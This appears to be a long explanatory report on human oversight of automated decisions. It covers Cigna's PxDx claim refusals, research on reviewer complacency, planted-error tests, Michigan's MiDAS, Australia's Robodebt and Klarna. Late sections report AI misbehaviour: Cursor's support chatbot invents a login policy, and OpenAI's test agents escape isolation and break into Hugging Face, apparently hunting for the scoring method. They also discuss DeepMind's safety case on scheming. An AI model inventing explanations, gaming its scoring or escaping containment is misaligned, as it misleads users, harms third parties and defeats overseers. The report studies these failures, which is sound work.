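The best-known allegation of nominal human oversight concerns a system much simpler than current AI. The US health insurer Cigna adopted PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", more than a decade ago. The system checks whether the treatment on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to sign the refusal.

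In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna doctors signed claim refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

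Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims. The expense of human review had protected patients with small claims, and PxDx removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged "a negative customer experience" in a company presentation, and added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

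Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was one who did, after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read his medical record and reversed the decision, seven months after the test. The evidence justifying the test was in that record, so even a skilled reviewer could not have caught the error without opening it.

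Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment, so they never denied anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

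Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its health plans required. Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The court had to accept the patients' allegations as true at that stage, and on those allegations, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

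In the same ruling, the judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna had produced evidence that every PxDx refusal generates a particular letter, and those three had not received one.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class. No trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure, which Cigna denies. The court has scheduled one for 30 November 2027.

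If the figure is roughly right, it is strong evidence that the doctors added little, but much weaker evidence about how many refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it identified care that Cigna considered unneeded or harmful. If the list was very accurate, the review rule might justify skipping the doctor, although Cigna's plans promised one. Cigna could have tested whether its doctors caught errors by taking a few hundred past claims whose files showed that a mismatched treatment was necessary, mixing them into the queue, and counting how many the doctors approved for payment.

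### Why reviewers stop looking

Reviewers may lose attention even without a quota, and a better AI system can make this worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. A random subset received recommendations from an AI, and Dell'Acqua varied how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

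Something similar could happen at the payments company. Suppose an upgrade cuts the system's error rate from 3% to 2%, but reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 67% to 20%. The share of payments still wrong after review then rises from 1% to 1.6%. At that catch rate, the upgrade reduces errors overall only if it brings the system's own error rate below 1.25%. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged a short series of CVs, so the experiment doesn't show how far attention falls over months of real work.

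*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models a related problem, in which an organisation chooses whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims better, but only the person can be motivated to investigate which option is best, and they have little reason to do so if their view won't count. An organisation that needs this effort is therefore more likely to give the person the final say. It may even invest less in making the AI reliable, or accept a biased one.

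At the payments company, a reviewer who can object but not decide has little power to stop a payment. If each objection takes six minutes and supervisors overrule nine in ten, the reviewer spends an hour on objections for every payment stopped. Giving reviewers the authority to decide would help. Buying a worse AI to keep them alert seems wasteful, because planting a few harmless errors in the queue could have some of the same effect.

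Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces plans, reasoning and requests for permission faster than anyone can read them, so people begin to approve without paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time, people also lose practice at the task itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in which automation takes over the routine work that keeps people ready for the rare cases where it fails.

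Careless approvals can also make the system worse. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains the system on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later reviewers will see even fewer signs of error.

Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for authorisation in the middle of a long series of actions. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The paper reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own, and some of the evidence it cites is self-reported difficulties.

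The supply of skilled reviewers may also shrink as AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and add that senior staff can speed up the decline by turning their knowledge into training data for the system that replaces them. A company saves on junior salaries immediately, while the shortage of reviewers appears years later and partly at other companies that would have hired those people. Catalini and colleagues suggest AI-generated practice cases as a partial remedy, since these can help people learn faster than they would on the job.

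### When oversight rules legitimise a bad system

Many laws and policies, including the EU AI Act, rely on a human reviewer to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies also do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. Officials can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that person can take the blame when it fails.

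Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan before adoption.

The value of human review depends on how many errors reviewers catch, so some critics go too far when they say that it is useless. The payments company's $3 review is a waste of money at a catch rate of 20%, but well worth having at 67%. Green's evidence is a good reason not to assume the higher figure, but an organisation still has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate.

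### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to place known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and her co-authors call these planted errors "canaries". Testers should base them on mistakes the system has actually made, because invented ones are often too obvious. Reviewers should see them in their normal queue and on their normal screen, while working to their normal quota. A test in a quiet room with no deadline measures what reviewers can do, which may be far better than what they do at work.

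The test also needs correct cases of similar difficulty. Without them, a reviewer who objected to everything would score 100%.

The number of errors to plant depends on how close the reviewers' catch rate is to the break-even rate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate and compares it with the payments company's 25%.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Likely range of the true catch rate | Is a $3 review worth it? |
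|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 (65%) | 43% to 82% | Yes |
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 8% to 42% | Can't tell |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 13% to 29% | Can't tell |
| 400 | 80 (20%) | 16% to 24% | No |

A small test can therefore show that a good team meets the threshold, but the company needs hundreds of planted errors to be confident that a weak team falls below it. Reviewing 400 planted errors costs $1,200 in staff time, plus the work of preparing them. This is little compared with the $3 million the company spends reviewing a million payments.

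The company should spread the test errors thinly through the queue. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images like those from airport baggage scanners missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test with an error in every fifth payment would probably make the reviewers look better than they are. If the company spreads its 400 errors over 40,000 payments, the share of wrong payments rises only from 3% to about 4%.

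An average catch rate can also conceal which errors reviewers miss. Suppose half the system's errors cost $20 each and the other half cost $780, which gives the usual average of $400. If reviewers catch 90% of the cheap errors and 20% of the expensive ones, their overall catch rate is 55%, well above the break-even rate. If they caught both types at that rate, each review would prevent $6.60 of loss. Because they miss most of the expensive errors, each review prevents only $2.61, which is less than it costs. The test should therefore report a separate catch rate for each type of error, and the deployer should weight each type by its cost.

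Planted errors may still be easier to catch than the system's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the checker does equally well on both. If the payments reviewers miss a third of the planted errors but 60% of the system's own, the ratio is 1.8. Review then leaves 1.8% of payments wrong instead of 1%, and prevents $4.80 of loss instead of $8. The company needs a second, careful audit of payments that reviewers have already approved to measure the miss rate on the system's own errors.

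### Tracking time, overrides and unaided skill

A planted-error test measures human review only occasionally, but other indicators can reveal problems between tests. Ghanem sets out seven conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator. The table pairs them with invented warning signs from the payments company.

| Condition | Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors without the AI's help | Falls from 70% to 40% in a year |
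| Time | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue | Reviewers have 36 seconds for a three-minute check |
| Information | Gaps in the records of decisions | Reviewers see the amount but not the invoice |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | Share of cases where the reviewer records a view first; how often the two disagree | Nobody records a view first |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time; overrides against the system's error rate | Reviewers change 0.3% of payments when 3% are wrong |
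| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | The review team reports to a manager with a bonus for payments made without staff |
| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in a drill | The company has never held a drill |

Ghanem's article is conceptual and doesn't test these conditions experimentally. It also leaves organisations to set their own thresholds, so the table is more useful for finding weak points in a check than for scoring it overall.

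The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, is probably the cheapest of these indicators to use. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of decisions they change, so dividing the override rate by the system's error rate gives an upper limit on the share of errors they catch. If they change 0.3% of payments and the system gets 3% wrong, they catch at most 10% of the errors. The company can tell from these two numbers alone that the $3 review isn't worth its cost.

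That calculation needs an up-to-date error rate from an independent audit. A falling override rate could mean that reviewers have given up or that the system has improved. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a high approval rate by itself is consistent with both.

Review time is more useful for identifying bad checks than for confirming good ones. No one can compare an invoice with a supplier's records in a second, but a reviewer who takes three minutes may have spent them reading email. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when cases become more complex. They also suggest recording whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes go up.

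When reviewers miss many errors, testing them without the AI's answer can help explain why. The company can give them some planted errors with the answer visible and similar ones with it hidden. If they catch 70% without the answer and 20% with it, they can do the job but defer to the system. If they catch 20% either way, they probably lack the skill or the information, and telling them to be more sceptical won't help.

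According to American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends asking reviewers to rate their confidence before and after checking an output. High confidence with low accuracy suggests that they have grown complacent.

### How the test can mislead or do harm

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. A test invoice might have an unusually round number, an unfamiliar supplier, or a timestamp from the hour when the quality team works. Reviewers quickly tell each other what to look for, and the catch rate then measures how well they spot tests. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases confidential and replacing them regularly. The company should still tell reviewers that it runs tests, which is fairer to them and may keep them alert.

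A planted error can also do real damage if a reviewer misses it. To avoid paying a test invoice with a false bank account, a company can mark test payments in a part of the system that reviewers can't see, and block their release whatever the reviewer decides. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds the image of a weapon to a bag's X-ray and tells the screener about it after they respond. In medicine, using old cases with known outcomes is safer than altering a living patient's record. The organisation should also remove planted cases from its accounts and from any data it uses to train the system.

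Some reviewers will object more often to look diligent. Someone who stops 20% of payments at random will catch about 20% of the planted errors without reading anything. The correct payments in the test show when this is happening, because a random reviewer will stop about 20% of those too. A reviewer who catches 67% of errors and stops 2% of correct payments is clearly telling them apart.

Needless objections also cost money. Suppose reviewers stop 10% of correct payments, and each stop costs $20 in delay and phone calls. That adds about $1.94 to the average cost of a review. The review is still worthwhile at a catch rate of 67%, but its net benefit falls from $5 to about $3.06.

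These problems get worse if managers use the results to rank or pay individual reviewers. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law. Coney advises sharing anonymised results with the whole team. If half the team misses the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the quota or the training than any one person.

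### Repairing or replacing a failed check

When a check fails the test, the organisation can work out how much a repair is worth. Raising the payments reviewers' catch rate from 20% to 67% would prevent another $5.60 of loss per payment. A repair that costs less than that per payment is worthwhile for the company and everyone else combined, as long as the repaired review is also worth its total cost. The company would gain only $1.40 of the $5.60, so it may refuse a repair that is worthwhile overall.

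The right fix depends on what the indicators show. Reviewers who do well when the AI's answer is hidden might record their own view before seeing it, as both Ghanem and Mitchell's team recommend. Reviewers who have lost the skill need regular practice without the AI. If reviewers lack time, training won't help, and the company has to lower the quota or send them fewer cases. It should then repeat the test to check whether the change worked.

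Some checks aren't worth repairing. Ghanem predicts that when volume is high, auditing a sample of a system's actions within strict limits will catch more errors than having people approve every action. This is still a hypothesis, and an audit finds errors only after they have taken effect, so it suits actions that are easy to reverse. Money sent to the wrong bank account can be hard to recover, so the payments company might do better to check account numbers automatically against suppliers' verified details and give its reviewers three minutes per payment for the riskiest fifth.

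If it does this, the company should also stop telling customers that a person approves every payment. A customer who believes someone has already checked the account number has less reason to check it.

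## What happened when organisations cut human checking

Government agencies in Michigan and Australia, the payments company Klarna and the AI developer OpenAI have had to explain publicly what their systems did when nobody was checking each step. Such cases become known because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often cutting checks ends badly. The Swedish mammography trial also cut checking, and screening got no worse. The failures are more useful for learning what each organisation stood to gain, who noticed the errors, and what made it change its approach.

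### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $44 million. MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage and benefit records, so it was much simpler than current AI. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) reports that the agency wanted to pay only people entitled to benefits, handle claims faster, and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

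The old system required some human involvement before the agency could accuse anyone of fraud, but MiDAS could identify a suspected fraud, decide the case and set the penalty by itself. The number of people under suspicion soon grew fivefold. The penalty was 400% of the disputed amount, so someone accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000. The state could collect this from their wages and tax refunds.

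The agency therefore stood to spend less on staff and collect more in penalties by removing the check. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a briefing for state legislators, reports that the agency's penalty and interest account took in $26.7 million in the financial year before MiDAS started and $61.0 million in 2015–16. Until 2015 the money could pay only for running the agency. Legislators then widened its uses and spent some of it on job training, and in late 2016 they took $10 million to help balance the state budget, so the legislature was also gaining from the penalties.

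Not all of this income came from MiDAS. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers who pay late, and its income had been rising since 2009–10. Gielczyk writes that the share paid by wrongly accused people is unknown. Charette writes that the agency's funds grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. The account's yearly balances suggest slower growth, from $3.1 million in 2011 to $35.1 million just before MiDAS began and $63.5 million a year later.

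Lawyers for unemployed people noticed a jump in appeals against fraud findings and saw the accusations repeatedly fail. They traced many of them to MiDAS operating without human involvement. The agency kept defending the system despite internal warnings. It says it stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, while Charette says this happened in September, after pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit filed that month. The date affects how much credit the lawsuit deserves for the change.

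### How wrong MiDAS was

The best-known figure about MiDAS is its 93% error rate, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December of that year. It comes from a first review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, responded by demanding that the state re-examine every case.

The agency finished that work in August 2017. It had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). These percentages are better for comparing the two groups than the 93%, which covers only an early batch. For the final figure to be 85%, the agency must have reversed about three quarters of the remaining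 computer-only findings.

Comparing the two groups' error rates can't establish the investigators' catch rate, because cases weren't assigned to the groups at random. Using 85% as the error rate without review (*p*) and 44% as the rate with it (*r*) would give a catch rate of 48%, but the cases that went to an investigator may have been easier or harder to judge from the start. Staff had also been in contact with the claimants in those cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so any benefit could have come from the extra information rather than the investigator's judgement. Both rates also leave out 4,955 cases already settled through appeals.

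A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefit, but they didn't have to pay the 400% penalty.

The review also identified errors by investigators. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account, covers 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as if they earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when they were out of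 work.

Human involvement did little to prevent this mistake, because averaging was the agency's own practice. The federal labour department later disallowed averaging for this purpose, and the agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some reversals probably cleared people who had worked while claiming. Without the reversals over averaging, the rate in the batch would have been about 13%.

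Even with these problems, the gap between 85% and 44% is large, so the investigators probably made some difference. But a check that leaves 44% of fraud accusations unsupported is very poor. Michigan needed to restore human review and also change the rule the reviewers applied.

### What Michigan paid

In 2017 the agency began refunding $20.8 million, some of it from the penalty account, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Democratic legislators complained that the refunds left out the late fees and court costs families had run up. A federal lawsuit ended the same year in an agreement that made the agency's existing reforms binding, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). New state laws cut the penalties for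 fraud, which reduced what the state could gain from a false accusation.

Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman*, a class action that began in 2015, the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). Earlier rulings had restricted the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused shared the settlement (University of Michigan, 2024), so the average payment was at most about $6,700.

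A deadline thus limited what the state paid more than any finding about who had been harmed. Most people outside the settlement received a refund at most, and those who had lost a house or gone bankrupt while fighting the accusation got no compensation for that loss.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare department used averaging on a larger scale. It had long checked the earnings that benefit recipients reported against their tax records. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer contacted the recipient, examined the file and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year, according to the later Royal Commission's overview, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

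The scheme popularly known as Robodebt replaced most of this work from 2015. According to extracts from the Commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia, the department began treating tax data as the main evidence of earnings, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed the figures. Recipients had to supply details to contradict the figures, or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. At one stage in 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 reviews a week.

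Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. The software spreads that income over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person owes nothing. One call to the employer would have revealed this, but the department had passed the job of checking to recipients, some of whom needed payslips from as far back as 2010.

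The government stood to save money from the scheme, which it announced in 2015 as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, described in a preface republished in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The Commission put the savings at about A$406 million and the cost at about A$971 million, so the scheme lost money even before the latest compensation.

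The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some went without food or fell deeply into debt, and some died by suicide.

These errors soon became widely known, unlike the early ones in Michigan. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but that the government kept it going until November 2019. The government insisted the system was working as intended and rejected a parliamentary group's call to halt it. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four names for successive versions of the programme. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone only in the month the Federal Court ruled against it.

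The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner for not intervening earlier. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. It also found that averaging, as the department used it, didn't give accurate results. Any check that relies on public servants to report honestly can fail if they hide legal problems.

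A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. The claimants' lawyers went back to court after the Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, most of which seems to be money it repaid or stopped demanding.

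The government therefore ended up with a fairly high borne share (*s*), at least of the financial losses. This did little to deter the people who designed the scheme, because they could count the savings in the 2015 budget and a different government approved the last payment eleven years later. Anyone estimating *s* to predict a deployer's behaviour should use the share its managers expect to pay while they are still in charge.

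### Klarna and Cursor

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and would add $40 million to that year's profit. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, solved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven, and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries.

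These were better measures than a containment rate, because customers who get a wrong answer often come back, and a count of repeat enquiries would include those returns. But Klarna chose the figures itself, and it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which it did in September 2025. A story about large savings from AI would have appealed to investors.

In early 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, began promising that customers would always be able to reach a person. In May he told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised customer service, which led to "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting remote staff who could work flexible hours. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a security executive who blames the reversal on complaints about answers the chatbot had invented. Siemiatkowski's explanation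 was broader, and neither account includes an error rate.

In November 2025, Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. The company had restored a way for customers to appeal to a person, but the chatbot still answered most questions without prior approval. Under the review rule, that arrangement would be justified if the chatbot is accurate enough.

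Siemiatkowski was describing a measurement error. The company had given too much weight to a visible cost and too little to the quality of service, on which its sales depended. No court or regulator forced the company to change, though its mistake had also wasted customers' time.

Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, learned of a mistake much faster. In April 2025 users complained that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. A support chatbot that signed its email "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. Users shared their experiences on the forums Reddit and Hacker News, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within days a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. Cursor's users are programmers, so they were better placed than most customers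 to spot a false explanation of a software fault and to move to a competitor.

The table compares how long each organisation took to change course.

| | Who bore most of the cost at first | Who exposed the errors | Time before the organisation changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | People accused of fraud | Lawyers handling appeals | Nearly two years |
| Australia | Benefit recipients | Recipients, then the courts | More than four years |
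| Klarna | Klarna and its customers | Customers and the company itself | About a year |
| Anysphere | Anysphere and its customers | Users on public forums | Days |

The organisations that felt the cost of their errors sooner also acted sooner, as expected from the share of that cost each one bore. Four cases can't prove this, though, and they differ in other ways. For example, a government can take money from people who have no alternative provider, and admitting a mistake may expose it to claims from hundreds of thousands of them. Health insurers, which can save money by wrongly refusing care, have more in common with the two governments than with Klarna.

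### Release pressure at AI laboratories

AI developers decide how much to check their own models, both before release and while their staff use them. An early release can win customers, but much of the harm from a badly tested model may fall on people outside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, write that developers are under "intense commercial pressure to release AI products". They mention this in passing, while discussing how fast outside reviewers would have to work, and offer no evidence from inside a company. The team of six worked part-time for three months, mostly from public documents.

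Reviewers examined a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Part of its reasoning was that people would supervise the model at least as well as they supervise human employees, so only an exceptionally stealthy model could evade them.

Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind never specified this supervision, including who would review the model's work and who could stop the model. Like Mitchell and her co-authors, they expect supervision to weaken in practice, partly because staff may relax a model's permissions to save time. They call this organisational drift and point out that it can happen even if the model has no harmful aims.

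DeepMind had listed economic incentives to reduce oversight among the reasons its argument might fail, but according to the reviewers, it proposed no organisational commitments to counter them. This is better evidence than the remark about commercial pressure because the developer acknowledged the problem, but it describes a risk rather than something that happened. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They also praised the company for publishing an argument that others could criticise.

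Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents, neither involving AI or stealth, to show that ordinary supervision can miss a disastrous change. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight lost its own money, but much of the damage from CrowdStrike's update fell on its customers and the people they served.

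### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Although this was not a commercial deployment, it harmed another company. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

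OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company.

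California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on this claim.

A technical failure explains the break-in more directly. The isolation failed, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI had removed a human check to save time or money. Unlike Michigan, which collected penalties from the people it wrongly accused, OpenAI gained nothing from the error. If METR is right about what the agents were trying to do, Goodhart's law may also help explain the break-in, because training that rewards a model for its score could teach it to look for the scoring method instead of doing the task.

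Incentives may still help explain why the isolation was weak. Containment and monitoring slow down research, and a developer racing competitors has reason to do less of both when others would bear part of the harm from a failure. The September incident gives some support to this explanation, because a model gained internet access again after OpenAI had already received one serious warning. OpenAI was able to build the new safeguards, but that doesn't explain why it hadn't built them earlier. It may have judged them too expensive or not foreseen the need.

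Internal records could help settle the question. If staff asked for stronger isolation before July and managers refused because of a deadline, incentives would be largely to blame. If nobody raised the problem, a technical misjudgement would be more likely, although release pressure can also discourage people from speaking up. California's lawsuit may uncover such records. For now, the evidence better supports technical failure as the main cause, with incentives as a plausible contributor.

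### How common unreviewed changes are

Famous failures are poor evidence of what most organisations do, and the available surveys are weak. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked whether organisations let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without a person's approval. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%.

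In the August group, 32% already allowed such changes, but only for specific agents or changes they considered low-risk. Another 24% were working towards allowing them. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the 56% by about nine percentage points in either direction. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group each month, drawn from readers and panel members who chose to take part. People with the final say over buying AI made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August one.

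Plumb argues that this change in the mix can't fully explain the drop, because the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. That is a fair point, but the two groups may have differed in ways that VentureBeat didn't record. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. It is unlikely that so many organisations adopted a tool within a month, which makes it more likely that the surveys reached different kinds of organisation.

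If the drop is real, nobody knows what caused it. News of the Hugging Face break-in, or failures of their own, could have made some managers more cautious. Among August respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. That is a reason not to rely on automated tests alone, but it isn't an error rate, because an organisation with one failure in hundreds of releases counts the same as one whose only release failed.

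## Changing targets, budgets and authority inside the organisation

At the payments company, the people in charge of the review gain by dropping it, because the cost of the extra errors comes out of the finance department's budget or nobody's. A manager or board can change these incentives without waiting for a court or regulator, by revising what the organisation measures, who inside it pays for errors and who can stop the system. Hardly anyone has tested these changes on AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from banking, software and other older fields.

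### Pairing volume targets with audited errors

Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, advised managers in *High Output Management* (1983) to choose their measures in pairs, so that pushing too hard on one number shows up in the other. A manager who watches stock levels, for example, should also watch how often stock runs out. An organisation that sets a volume target for an AI system should also track the system's audited error rate and its repeat-contact rate, the share of customers who come back with the same problem.

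Tracking repeat contacts and reviewing conversations each reveal errors that the other misses. A customer who buys a part they didn't need will probably contact the company again within a month. A customer who accepts a smaller refund than they were owed may never find out, so only someone reading the conversation would catch the mistake. The repeat-contact rate has to include phone calls and emails, since a customer who gives up on the chatbot may try those next.

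In the opening example, an audit of 300 random answers a month would find about three wrong ones with the review in place and about 15 without it. Auditing an answer carefully costs $5, so the audit would cost $1,500 a month, while reading every answer costs $10,000. The company could pay the volume bonus only in months when the audited error rate stays below 2%. Combining volume and accuracy into one score would be riskier, because the team could make up for wrong answers by handling more contacts. However, with a fixed limit, a team already well below 2% gains nothing by improving.

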